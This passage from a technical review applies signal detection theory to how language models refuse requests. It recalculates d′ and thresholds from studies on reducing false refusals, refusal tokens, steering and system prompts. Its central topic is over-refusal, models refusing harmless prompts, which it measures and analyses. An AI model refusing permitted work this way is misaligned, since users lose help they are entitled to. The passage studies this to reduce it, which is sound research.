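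DCR somewhat reduced general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 56% to 51% on the harder part of ARC, another science test.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that pushing activations apart lowers K, but one step does not follow. They derive an upper bound on K, show that this bound is *at least* as large as the weighted inner product of the activations, and then treat it as *at most* that large. They also measured K directly and found that K between toxic and borderline prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage. However, the borderline prompts they measured came from the 250 used to train that stage, so the measurement does not show that K falls for new prompts.

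### Leaving out the refusal sentence

A typical safety example answers a harmful request with a stock sentence, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and then gives the reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the stock sentence and kept the reasons. For example, the response to a request to blow up a house explains that doing so is dangerous and illegal.

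They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the safety responses to keep other differences between the versions as small as possible. The table compares responses that contain the refusal sentence and the reasons with those that contain only the reasons. The "direct" requests are plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The "harder" requests come from four sets that include attempts to get around refusal by clever wording. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and OKTest. The author calculated d′ and c from averages over the sets of each kind, using the harder requests for c.

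| | Direct harmful compliance | Harder harmful compliance | Benign refused | d′ (direct) | d′ (harder) | c (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, sentence and reasons | 2% | 21% | 60% | 1.80 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Reasons only | 4% | 20% | 34.5% | 2.15 | 1.24 | −0.22 |
| **Mistral-7B**, sentence and reasons | 0.5% | 16% | 48% | 2.63 | 1.04 | −0.47 |
| Reasons only | 5% | 15% | 24% | 2.35 | 1.74 | −0.17 |
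| **Gemma-2-9B**, sentence and reasons | 2% | 14% | 52.5% | 1.99 | 1.02 | −0.57 |
| Reasons only | 1.5% | 13% | 31.5% | 2.65 | 1.61 | −0.32 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, sentence and reasons | 2% | 16% | 54% | 1.95 | 0.89 | −0.55 |
| Reasons only | 3% | 15% | 29.5% | 2.42 | 1.58 | −0.25 |

On the direct requests, d′ rose in three models and fell in Mistral. These values depend on a handful of harmful answers, and Mistral's 2.63 comes from a nearly perfect score. On the harder requests, which leave more room for differences, every model showed the same pattern. Harmful compliance fell by about a point, false refusals fell by 21 to 26 points, d′ rose by 0.6 to 0.7, and c rose by about 0.3. Training on reasons alone improved discrimination and raised the threshold. The size of the gain is less certain because Kim and Kim's judge counted any apology or disclaimer on a harmless prompt as a refusal, even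 if an answer followed.

Llama refused 61% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the refusal sentence came at the beginning of the response, and 40% when it came at the end. Beginning every safety response by thanking the user for asking led to nearly as many refusals, 56%, compared with 29% for reasons alone. A single sentence of reasons, about as long as the refusal sentence, worked as well as the full version, so length was not the cause. These results fit the account in terms of G. If hundreds of examples train the same opening, their updates add up, and the model can learn to produce that opening in response to superficial features of a request.

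Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal sentence only where a request contained a particular word. With "shoot" as the word, Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with requests about drugs and stealing did not change, and compliance with requests about killing fell by only 2 points. But compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose, so the effect was not confined to the chosen word.

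More safety data widened the gap in false-refusal rates between training on refusal sentences and training on reasons. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, a Llama model trained on refusal sentences alone refused 82% of harmless prompts, up from 54%. The model trained on reasons alone refused about 34% with either amount. Leaving out the refusal sentence also lowered the false-refusal rate by 19 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

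### Benign data that match the triggers

Many developers add ordinary benign examples to safety training to limit over-refusal. Xue and colleagues argue that these examples are too unlike the harmful ones to prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble them. They instead trained on the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers, so that each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with much of the same content. They needed 248 of these examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca.

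The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and for reinforcement learning (RL) with an automatic check on whether a response is harmful. The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of unsafe request, and the harmless ones from OR-Bench's hard subset. The last column instead uses JailbreakBench (100 harmful requests and 100 benign counterparts) and applies the log-linear correction. The author calculated all d′ and c values.

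| | Harmful compliance | OR-Bench hard refused | d′ | c | d′ on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3 uncensored**, before | 85.7% | 16.8% | −0.11 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| SFT, Alpaca | 1.4% | 99.9% | −0.76 | −2.59 | 0.88 |
| SFT, matched | 8.0% | 59.2% | 1.18 | −0.82 | 1.67 |
| RL, Alpaca | 8.2% | 98.5% | −0.77 | −1.78 | 2.14 |
| RL, matched | 25.3% | 57.1% | 0.49 | −0.42 | 2.51 |
| **Qwen2.5 uncensored**, before | 90.7% | 10.4% | −0.06 | 1.29 | 0.76 |
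| SFT, Alpaca | 0.5% | 99.6% | 0.00 | −2.61 | 1.32 |
| SFT, matched | 4.9% | 51.6% | 1.62 | −0.85 | 1.51 |

With Alpaca as the benign data, the models refused almost everything in the first pair of test sets. Matched data raised the refusal threshold considerably, which accounts for the extra harmful answers. It also raised d′ by 1.3 to 1.9. On JailbreakBench, the gain in d′ over Alpaca is only 0.2 to 0.8, which could be noise with 100 requests of each kind. The rise in threshold is certain, but the gain in d′ is clear only on the first pair.

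Xue and colleagues write that their data brought false refusals below the original model's level, but their results contradict this. On Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, uncensored Llama-3 refused 5% of requests before training, 21.1% after SFT with matched data and 57.2% after SFT with Alpaca.

They also tested how close the match has to be by training on paraphrases that kept less of each trigger. As the match loosened, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to about 4%. They describe this as a trade-off between the two errors, which is partly right. Looser matches made the model more cautious, with c falling from −0.30 to −0.99, but also less discriminating, with d′ falling from 2.21 to 1.70 and then 1.46 (author's calculation).

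López-Ávila and colleagues took matching further by generating pairs of harmful and benign requests on the same political topic. Adding about 5,000 of the benign requests to the refusal data cut false refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. With 1,539 test requests on each side, d′ rose from 1.84 to 2.89 and c from −0.48 to 0.29 (author's calculation). Both changes are far larger than sampling error would explain. By contrast, a more balanced replay buffer reliably raised the threshold in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment but did not clearly improve discrimination.

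### Were the test prompts too familiar?

Test authors often write borderline-benign prompts the same way, by putting an alarming word in a harmless question. A model trained on such prompts could learn to recognise this pattern without getting better at judging harm. Its measured d′ would rise, but its users would see little benefit.

This objection applies least to Kim and Kim, who added no borderline-benign prompts to the training data. They trained their models with and without the refusal sentence on the same requests, so familiarity with the test prompts cannot explain the difference between the models. Xue and colleagues made their benign examples from harmful training requests and chose training sets that did not overlap with their tests, but they do not report checking for near-duplicates.

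Lu and colleagues trained on XSTest's harmless prompts, so the XSTest column for DCR mainly measures how well the model learned its training data. To address this, they tested on four sets of harmless prompts that DCR had not seen, including OR-Bench, and gave the augmented version the same XSTest prompts as ordinary training examples. DCR had a higher d′ than the augmented version on OR-Bench in all three models, so exposure to the prompts does not account for the whole gain.

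The objection applies more strongly to the political pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues built their test pairs from a separate source of prompts with different subtopics, but used the same pair generator as for training. They had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test pairs.

Chen and colleagues independently compared DCR with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on three models that had already had safety training. They used the same kind of training data for both methods, including 100 borderline prompts, and tested the resulting models on two unseen sets, OKTest and CoCoNot. On Gemma-7B, DCR led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts but more unsafe answers. On the two Llama-2 models, it led to slightly more of both errors, which no change of threshold could explain. DCR's advantage over training directly on borderline prompts therefore did not carry over to these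 models.

The paper's own method, GOAL, combines a contrastive loss with a change to the updates that removes the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients from the gradients of borderline examples. On unseen prompts from OKTest, d′ (author's calculation) was 3.41 with GOAL and 2.65 with ordinary fine-tuning on Gemma-7B, and 4.09 and 3.46 respectively on Llama-2-7B. Both error rates were lower with GOAL on both models.

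## Drawing an ROC curve for a language model

The replay experiments measured one false-refusal rate and one hit rate for each model, and the rest of each ROC curve came from formulas that assume equal variance. Checking that assumption requires several operating points from the same model, obtained by varying a setting that changes how readily the model refuses but not how well it separates harmful requests from benign ones. Points from different models won't work, because models such as the 21 that Al Hasan and Biswas audited differ in discrimination as well as in threshold.

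### Scores read from the model's output

The most direct score to use is the model's own probability of refusing. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 200 user prompts, half of them toxic, and used the share of refusals as each prompt's score. For any cut-off, one can then count how many toxic and benign prompts score above it. A cut-off that flagged 10% of the benign prompts caught 50% of the toxic ones. At 1%, it caught none, apparently because some benign prompts drew a refusal in all 100 samples, so no toxic prompt could score higher.

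Hu and colleagues also use a score that avoids these ties and requires no sampling. Many refusals begin with the same few tokens, so the score is the logit for "Cannot" as the first token of the response. The table shows this score's detection results on two public collections of user prompts. The author calculated d′.

| Benign prompts flagged | ToxicChat: toxic caught | d′ | LMSYS-Chat: toxic caught | d′ |
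|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.7% | 1.83 | 82.1% | 2.20 |
| 1% | 34.0% | 1.91 | 43.7% | 2.17 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 1.70 | 2.0% | 1.04 |

This curve comes from actually sweeping the cut-off. On ToxicChat, it supports the equal-variance model fairly well, since d′ stays between 1.7 and 1.9 while the false-alarm rate changes a hundredfold. On LMSYS-Chat, d′ halves at the strictest cut-off. Only about five benign prompts score above that cut-off in either collection, so a few unusual prompts could explain the drop.

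The curve's shape also helps show whether the evidence is graded. A detector with only two internal states, alarmed and not alarmed, could raise its hit rate beyond a certain point only by refusing at random, so its ROC curve would be two straight segments on ordinary axes. The ToxicChat curve keeps bending. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 29 points of hits between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, but only about 4 between 1% and 10%.

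A first-token score assumes that refusals open in a predictable way. Lu and colleagues relax this a little by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal sentences, where the probability of each sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

P_refuse(x) = Σ_y Π_t p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Even so, the models that Kim and Kim trained to give reasons without a stock refusal would probably score low on this measure when they decline. In a comparison between fine-tuning methods, a change in wording could then look like a change in discrimination.

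Hu and colleagues got much better results by training a small classifier on the logits of all possible first tokens. It caught 81.2% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 3.21. Llama 2's output therefore contains more information about toxicity than the "Cannot" logit alone. But the classifier learned which tokens matter from labelled prompts, so its curve describes a new detector built on the model, not the model's own refusals.

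### A trained refusal token

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model so that its refusal rate could be adjusted afterwards. They put a special "refuse" token before every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token before every other answer, so the trained model begins each response with one of the two. At test time a developer picks a threshold T and inserts the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds T. The rest of the response is then usually a refusal.

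They trained Llama-3 8B this way and tested it on CoCoNot, which has 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Only some of the 1,000 are harmful; others are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The model refused 13.3% of the requests it should have answered with ordinary sampling of the token, and 22.8% with T at 0.1. The hit rate rose from about 93% to 96%, while d′ changed little, from 2.60 to 2.49 (author's calculation, with hit rates worked back from the published F1 scores), so T behaves like a threshold in this comparison.

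The token doesn't fully control the answer, though. The model answered after a refuse token 29 times out of 1,048, and refused after a respond token 46 times out of 323. In a second experiment, with questions about dates and recent events, the false-refusal rate never fell below about 35% however high Jain and colleagues set T. They attribute this to refusals the model learned from its general training data. Adjusting T in that experiment therefore couldn't reach the part of the curve with low false-refusal rates, where a developer would probably want to operate.

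They also found that the token's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual frequency of refusals. This matters less for an ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the requests, because rescaling every probability in the same way leaves that order unchanged. Calibration does matter for choosing a threshold. *RISA* (2026), a method that inspects a model's first response before choosing what to do, reports that one hand-picked threshold cannot replace a threshold calibrated for each model.

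For research on fine-tuning, the main drawback is that the token has to be part of the training, which changes the method under study. Jain and colleagues also did not test whether the token keeps its meaning when someone later fine-tunes the model on bank queries or code.

### Adding a refusal direction

Steering adds a multiple of a refusal direction r to an existing model's activations x while the model runs, x′ = x + αr, where the strength α is adjustable. Unlike a score, steering produces responses that a judge can label.

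In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted 11 such directions from Gemma-2-9B, each from a different kind of request that a model should decline or tends to decline wrongly. They steered the model along each direction at four strengths and tested it on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The table shows three of the directions at three strengths. Each cell gives the hit rate, the false-refusal rate and, in brackets, d′ (author's calculation, with the log-linear correction).

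| Direction taken from | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95%, 25% (2.27) | 97%, 59% (1.59) | 100%, 99% (0.40) |
| Ambiguous requests | 94%, 22% (2.28) | 96%, 40% (1.95) | 98%, 71% (1.42) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 89%, 22% (1.97) | 91%, 38% (1.62) | 95%, 69% (1.11) |

False refusals rise steeply while hits, already near the ceiling, barely rise, so d′ falls along every direction. Strong steering may damage the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence may also have unequal variances, in which case d′ would fall as the threshold drops even without damage. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

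The unsteered model's position is also in doubt. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse exactly half of each kind, yet with the weakest steering the model refused only 20% to 29% of the benign ones. Adding a refusal direction should not lower false refusals, so it is safer to compare the steered points with one another than with the unsteered point.

Gentler steering has given cleaner results on the related decision of when to use a tool. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tested whether models make this decision correctly and steered them towards acting. On one test, this moved Mistral-24B's criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13. Training models to imitate their own steered copies also moved the criterion, without a significant change in sensitivity, while a random direction of the same length did not have this effect. Training on correct answers moved the criterion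 but also raised sensitivity.

The same work gives a reason to doubt that models use finely graded evidence. Its questions describe a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and a rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to 3. Models mostly responded to the sign of this score rather than its size, and no model approved a tool reliably more often at 3 than at 1. If refusal works similarly, a grossly harmful request might produce little more evidence than a mildly harmful one. Models could still have a graded internal quantity, since their evidence could vary for reasons the rule doesn't measure, but that quantity would not measure how harmful a request is.

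### The system prompt as a dial

System prompts work even on models whose weights and logits are secret. The largest test of them is the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth, who wrote eight families of prompt, each with a different priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- clarify unclear requests
- rely on evidence
- follow higher-ranking instructions first
- treat outside text as untrusted
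- give safe partial help
- analyse harmful text without acting on it

Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts stated when it applied, and prompts at the third level also said what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts in total, and there was also a condition with no system prompt.

Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings and calculated d′ and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity. They then fitted a linear model to each measure and reported partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

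| Factor | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |

Varying prompt clarity comes closest to changing only the threshold. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed ones, while d′ did not differ significantly across the three levels of clarity (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

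Prompt family affects c less selectively than the values of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′ suggest. Between the most extreme families, average c differs by 0.25 and average d′ by 0.21, which is nearly as much. The effect on c is easier to detect because a change in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by its full amount, whereas a change in d′ moves each by only half. Gupta and Tanwisuth also report that the effects on d′ varied in direction between models, but their linear model has no term for this and counts the variation as unexplained. The 0.080 may therefore understate how much a prompt changes discrimination in any single model.

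The small samples for the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) make their results much less certain. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 is the highest of the 13, but the 28 requests that all the models shared include only eight unsafe ones, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini compares with the rest. The main finding doesn't depend on these three models. Prompt family has a partial η² of 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′ among the ten open-weight models alone, and 0.215 and 0.060 among all 13 models on the shared 28 requests.

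Gupta and Tanwisuth drew the study's ROC curve for each model by averaging its d′ over the prompt families and plotting the equal-variance curve for that average. They state that these curves are not empirical threshold sweeps. Because the curves assume equal variance, they cannot test that assumption. Fitting a line to each model's operating points on the z scale could test it, but the slope would be very uncertain because the points are close together. Average c varies by 0.25 between families, compared with 1.7 to 2.5 between the replay conditions.

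System prompts also change how often models refuse factual questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used four system prompts to make models more or less willing to answer. Their Refusal Index measures how well a model's refusals track its errors. It treats refusals and errors as the result of thresholds on two correlated, normally distributed variables. Between the least and most cautious prompts, the refusal rate changed by an average of 98% in relative terms and the index by 7%. The index rose for some models and fell for others, so these changes partly cancel in the average. Ignoring their signs, the average change across the five models is 18% (author's calculation), still far less than the change in refusals.

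### When the two curves differ in width

The equal-variance model gives harmful and benign requests the same spread of evidence. Harmful requests might well vary more, since some are blatant and others subtle. Let s be the standard deviation for benign requests divided by the standard deviation for harmful ones. If the peaks are μ apart and σ_h is the standard deviation for harmful requests, the ROC curve on the z scale is a straight line with slope s:

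z(H) = μ/σ_h + s · z(FA)

Subtracting z(FA) from both sides shows that d′ equals μ/σ_h − (1 − s) · z(FA), so it stays constant along the line only if s is 1. The measure that does stay constant divides the distance between the peaks by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(FA)]

When s is 1, d_a is the same as d′. The area under the curve is Φ(d_a/√2) for any s.

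Suppose a model's curve is z(H) = 1.5 + 0.6 · z(FA), so the standard deviation of the evidence is 1.67 times as large for harmful requests as for benign ones.

| False-refusal rate | Hit rate | d′ | c | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.6% | 2.16 | 0.57 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 84.0% | 1.84 | −0.08 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 93.3% | 1.50 | −0.75 | 1.82 |

Lowering the threshold from the first row to the last reduces d′ by 0.66, even though discrimination does not change. Someone who knew only the first row and assumed equal variances would predict 1.5% harmful compliance at a false-refusal rate of 50%. If they then measured 6.7%, they would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had damaged the model.

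Slopes like this do occur in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models answer thousands of factual questions and used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the evidence that it was correct. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 and were mostly lower in the two instruction-tuned models than in the pretrained one. Studies of human recognition memory typically find about 0.80. (Cacioli's printed formula for d_a attaches s to the hit rate, which conflicts with the paper's own definition of s. The version above fits the definition.)

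This is indirect evidence about refusal, because the task was to tell right answers from wrong ones. The bell-curve model also fits Cacioli's data imperfectly. For Llama-3-8B before instruction tuning, the slope of the line is 0.78, but fitting the two curves directly gives an s of 1.17, which is above 1 instead of below it.

Cacioli mainly tested whether temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random, works as a threshold dial, and found that it does not. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion but also increased the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Temperature changes which answer the model gives, so it changes what is being judged as well as the judgement. The same problem could arise with refusals, so ROC studies should keep the temperature fixed.

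### Do the replay checkpoints share a curve?

Unequal variances could change how we interpret Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results. In the earlier calculation from their OR-Bench rates, plain fine-tuning seemed to raise Llama's d′ from 1.14 to 1.73 and lower Mistral's from 1.30 to 1.05. Either change could in principle be a threshold shift along a curve whose slope isn't 1.

On the z scale, the line through Llama's base and plain points has a slope of 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.09 (all slopes and d_a values here are the author's calculations). This is within the range Cacioli found. If 0.67 is the true slope, fine-tuning did not change Llama's discrimination and only raised the threshold. The three replay conditions also fit this line. At their false-refusal rates, it predicts harmful compliance of 3.7% for DER, 3.3% for ER and 4.1% for DER++, and the observed rates are 2.9%,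 2.5% and 4.7%. But all three are so close to the base model that they barely test the line.

Mistral's slope is 1.40, which fits a pure threshold shift less well. A threshold shift alone would produce this slope only if the evidence varied more across benign requests than across harmful ones, and Llama's points imply the opposite on the same prompts. However, the standard error is about 0.3, so the data are also compatible with a slope of 1.

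Two points aren't enough to rule out a threshold shift for either model. If one point has both a higher hit rate and a higher false-refusal rate than the other, a rising line passes through both, and a threshold shift along that line would explain the difference. The next table gives d_a for four assumed values of the slope s to show how much the result depends on it.

| Assumed s | Llama base | Llama plain | Mistral base | Mistral plain | Mistral ER |
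|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.74 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.03 | 0.43 | 2.18 |

Plain fine-tuning improves Llama's discrimination if the slope s is above 0.67 and worsens it if s is below 0.67. It worsens Mistral's discrimination at any s below 1.4, and more so at lower values.

The conclusion about ER changes the most. Under equal variances, a threshold shift explained 39 of the 41 percentage points by which ER cut Mistral's harmful compliance. If s is 0.6, the base model's curve predicts 13.5% harmful compliance at ER's false-refusal rate, but the observed rate was 2.0%. The shift then explains about 30 of the 41 points, and better discrimination explains the rest. If s is above about 1.2, ER made discrimination worse.

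On Mistral, ER and DER++ differ in more than their thresholds, whatever plausible slope we assume for the ROC. Their false-refusal rates are similar, at 66.4% and 61.5%, but their harmful compliance rates are 2.0% and 8.3%. In z-coordinates, a line through these two points would have a slope of about 5, far outside the plausible range. The averages cover different task orders, but the HarmBench results for the same three orders give a slope of 5.5. Adding distillation to supervised replay apparently reduced Mistral's discrimination as well as making it less cautious.

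Estimating s directly would require a sweep of each checkpoint on the same prompts. The logits of the first response token would be enough for a first attempt, and computing them takes one forward pass per prompt.

### Curves that cross

When slopes differ, one model can be better at low false-refusal rates and worse at high ones. The curve from the worked example, z(H) = 1.5 + 0.6 · z(FA), and an equal-variance curve with d′ = 1.8 have almost identical areas under them, 0.901 and 0.898. At a false-refusal rate of 5%, a model with the first curve refuses 70% of harmful requests, and a model with the second refuses 56%. At a false-refusal rate of 50%, they refuse 93% and 96%. The curves cross at a false-refusal rate of about 23%.

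Neither model is the better detector overall, and no single number can rank them. The lines z(H) = a₁ + s₁ · z(FA) and z(H) = a₂ + s₂ · z(FA) cross at z(FA) = (a₂ − a₁)/(s₁ − s₂) if their slopes differ. They often cross at a false-refusal rate too extreme to matter in practice. The comparison matters only at rates a developer would accept.

ROC curves also cross in measured data. On ToxicChat, LlamaGuard, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 90.9% of toxic prompts at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 70.7% for Llama 2's "Cannot" logit. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, LlamaGuard caught 5.3% and the logit caught 8.3%. That reversal is a difference of only 11 of the 362 toxic prompts, so it may be due to chance, but it still shows that a large lead at one false-alarm rate does not guarantee a lead at a much lower one.

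### Several directions, one axis?

A more basic objection is that refusal has no single axis on which to set a threshold. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some were nearly at right angles. Deleting any one of them eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while deleting a direction built from all 11 kinds of request eliminated 81%. In Llama after ER, deleting the refusal direction extracted from that same model eliminated only 6% of refusals.

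Detection theory requires the model's various signals to combine into one quantity that determines whether the model refuses, but those signals don't have to lie along a single internal direction. Similarly, a radiologist may weigh the shape, edge and density of a shadow to arrive at one overall level of suspicion.

The steering results are consistent with that. Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions mainly changed how often the model refused, while the choice of direction affected how it worded the refusal. Their figures support this when the directions are compared at equal false-refusal rates. Four directions reached a false-refusal rate of 65% or 66% at some steering strength, with hit rates of 95%, 98%, 98% and 100%. Differences that small can easily arise by chance with 100 prompts. However, the researchers steered along one direction at a time, whereas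 fine-tuning changes many weights at once and could affect some kinds of refusal more than others.

Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that such separate changes are possible. They trained another version of their model with a different refusal token for each of CoCoNot's five categories. Suppressing one token mostly reduced refusals in its own category, except for requests that treat the model as a person. Lowering the threshold for only the two weakest categories raised the overall hit rate from about 92% to 94%, while false refusals rose from 11.6% to 11.9%. Lowering the threshold on the single token had caused many more false refusals for each extra hit. Some of this advantage may not be real, because they chose the two thresholds on the same requests they used for the test.

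If the refusal threshold can move separately for each subject, pooled results can show a loss of discrimination even when discrimination is unchanged within every subject. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones about both medicines and weapons, which gives a d′ of 2.56 for each subject. Fine-tuning then lowers c from 0 to −1 for weapons only. The model now refuses 98.9% of harmful and 38.9% of benign requests about weapons, which is still a d′ of 2.56. But with equal numbers of requests on each subject, the pooled refusal rates are 94.4% and 24.5%, which give a d′ of 2.28. Calculating d′ and c for each subject would show that only the threshold for weapons had moved, provided that the test set has enough harmful and benign requests on each subject.

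## Which requests count as harmful and which as benign

The calculations from the replay experiments mostly compared OR-Bench's toxic prompts with its hard harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested the same models on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so we can recalculate d′ with these as the benign set and the same harmful set. This change reverses one of the main results, which shows that d′ depends on the choice of benign prompts as well as on the model.

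### The replay models with a different benign set

The author calculated this table from the average rates that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report. The harmful requests are OR-Bench's toxic prompts throughout.

| | XSTest refused | d′ with XSTest | c with XSTest | d′ with OR-Bench hard | Gap between the benign sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, base | 4.8% | 1.84 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
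| Plain | 2.7% | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| DER | 7.9% | 1.73 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| ER | 28.0% | 2.64 | −0.74 | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| DER++ | 18.3% | 2.29 | −0.24 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| **Llama**, base | 4.8% | 3.40 | −0.04 | 1.14 | 2.26 |
| Plain | 4.1% | 2.30 | 0.59 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| DER | 4.5% | 3.59 | −0.10 | 1.22 | 2.37 |
| ER | 24.9% | 2.64 | −0.64 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| DER++ | 10.4% | 2.93 | −0.21 | 1.08 | 1.85 |

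Plain fine-tuning raised Llama's d′ by 0.58 when OR-Bench's hard prompts were the benign set, but lowered it by 1.10 when XSTest was. Each change is more than three standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The averages include different mixes of task orders, but this doesn't explain the opposite results, because Llama's d′ on XSTest still falls from 3.24 to 2.11 with HarmBench as the harmful set and the same three orders throughout.

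The reversal comes entirely from the benign prompts, because z(H) fell by 1.17 in both comparisons. The change in d′ is the change in z(H) minus the change in z(FA). On the hard prompts, Llama's refusals dropped from 72.4% to 12.3%, which lowered z(FA) by 1.76, so d′ rose. On XSTest, the base model refused only about 12 of the 250 prompts and the fine-tuned model about 10. With so little over-refusal to remove, z(FA) barely changed, and d′ fell by almost as much as z(H).

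The last column lets us compare the two benign sets. Because both values of d′ use the same hit rate, their difference is the distance between these sets on the model's scale of evidence. In base Llama, the hard prompts were 2.26 standard deviations above XSTest's prompts and 1.14 below the toxic ones. After plain fine-tuning, those distances were 0.58 and 1.73. Fine-tuning made Llama worse at separating toxic prompts from plainly harmless ones, but better at separating them from harmless prompts that sound bad.

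XSTest also helps test whether a threshold shift alone explains Llama's results. On the hard prompts, it could if Llama's ROC line had a slope of 0.67. On XSTest, the line through the base and plain points has a slope of about 16, and even at the edge of the sampling error the slope stays above 2, which is too steep for any plausible threshold shift.

Some of the XSTest refusals may have nothing to do with harm, though. For example, XSTest includes a request for James Bond's social security number. If a model replies that such a question makes no sense, Röttger and colleagues count the reply as compliance, but an automatic judge may count it as a refusal. If ten of each model's refusals were of this kind, d′ would fall by about 0.5 instead of 1.1.

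For Mistral, XSTest makes supervised replay look better. ER raised d′ from 1.84 to 2.64, a gain of more than three standard errors, whereas the rise on the hard prompts could have been noise. A threshold shift explains about 33 of the 41 points by which ER cut harmful compliance, compared with 39 with the hard prompts. DER++ changes from a small loss to a moderate gain. But on Llama, ER lowered d′ from 3.40 to 2.64, so supervised replay doesn't reliably improve discrimination on this test either.

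The results for c are more consistent. Plain fine-tuning raised the threshold and ER lowered it, in both models and with both benign sets. But the earlier finding that the conditions differ far more in c than in d′ does not hold for Llama on XSTest, where c varies by 1.2 and d′ by 1.3.

XSTest's harmless prompts are short handwritten questions, while the toxic prompts in this comparison come from a language model, so a model might separate the two partly by style. Using XSTest's unsafe contrasts would avoid this problem, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test their models on them.

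### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Lee Lusted and Robert Ledley assumed that a test's sensitivity (its hit rate) depends on the disease and not on the group of patients. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons this is wrong: most tests put a cut-off on a continuous quantity, and groups of patients differ in how severe their disease is. A test finds advanced cases more easily than early ones, so its hit rate depends on the proportion of each in the group.

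*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein with first reporting the problem, in 1978. They observed that sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test clears) could differ between subgroups of patients according to the severity and location of the disease. A test therefore looks most accurate when it is used to tell very sick people from very healthy ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an extreme case, a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which the accuracy measure was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in the comparison studies.

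*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately produced spectrum bias to illustrate it. It took 856 results from a population study of Covid antibodies and dropped the 241 with intermediate readings, which left only clear negatives and clear positives. XSTest made a similar selection by requiring every safe prompt to be clearly safe. OR-Bench's hard subset goes to the other extreme by including only safe prompts that several models had already refused, as if a study of a cancer test had recruited only healthy people whom several other tests had misdiagnosed.

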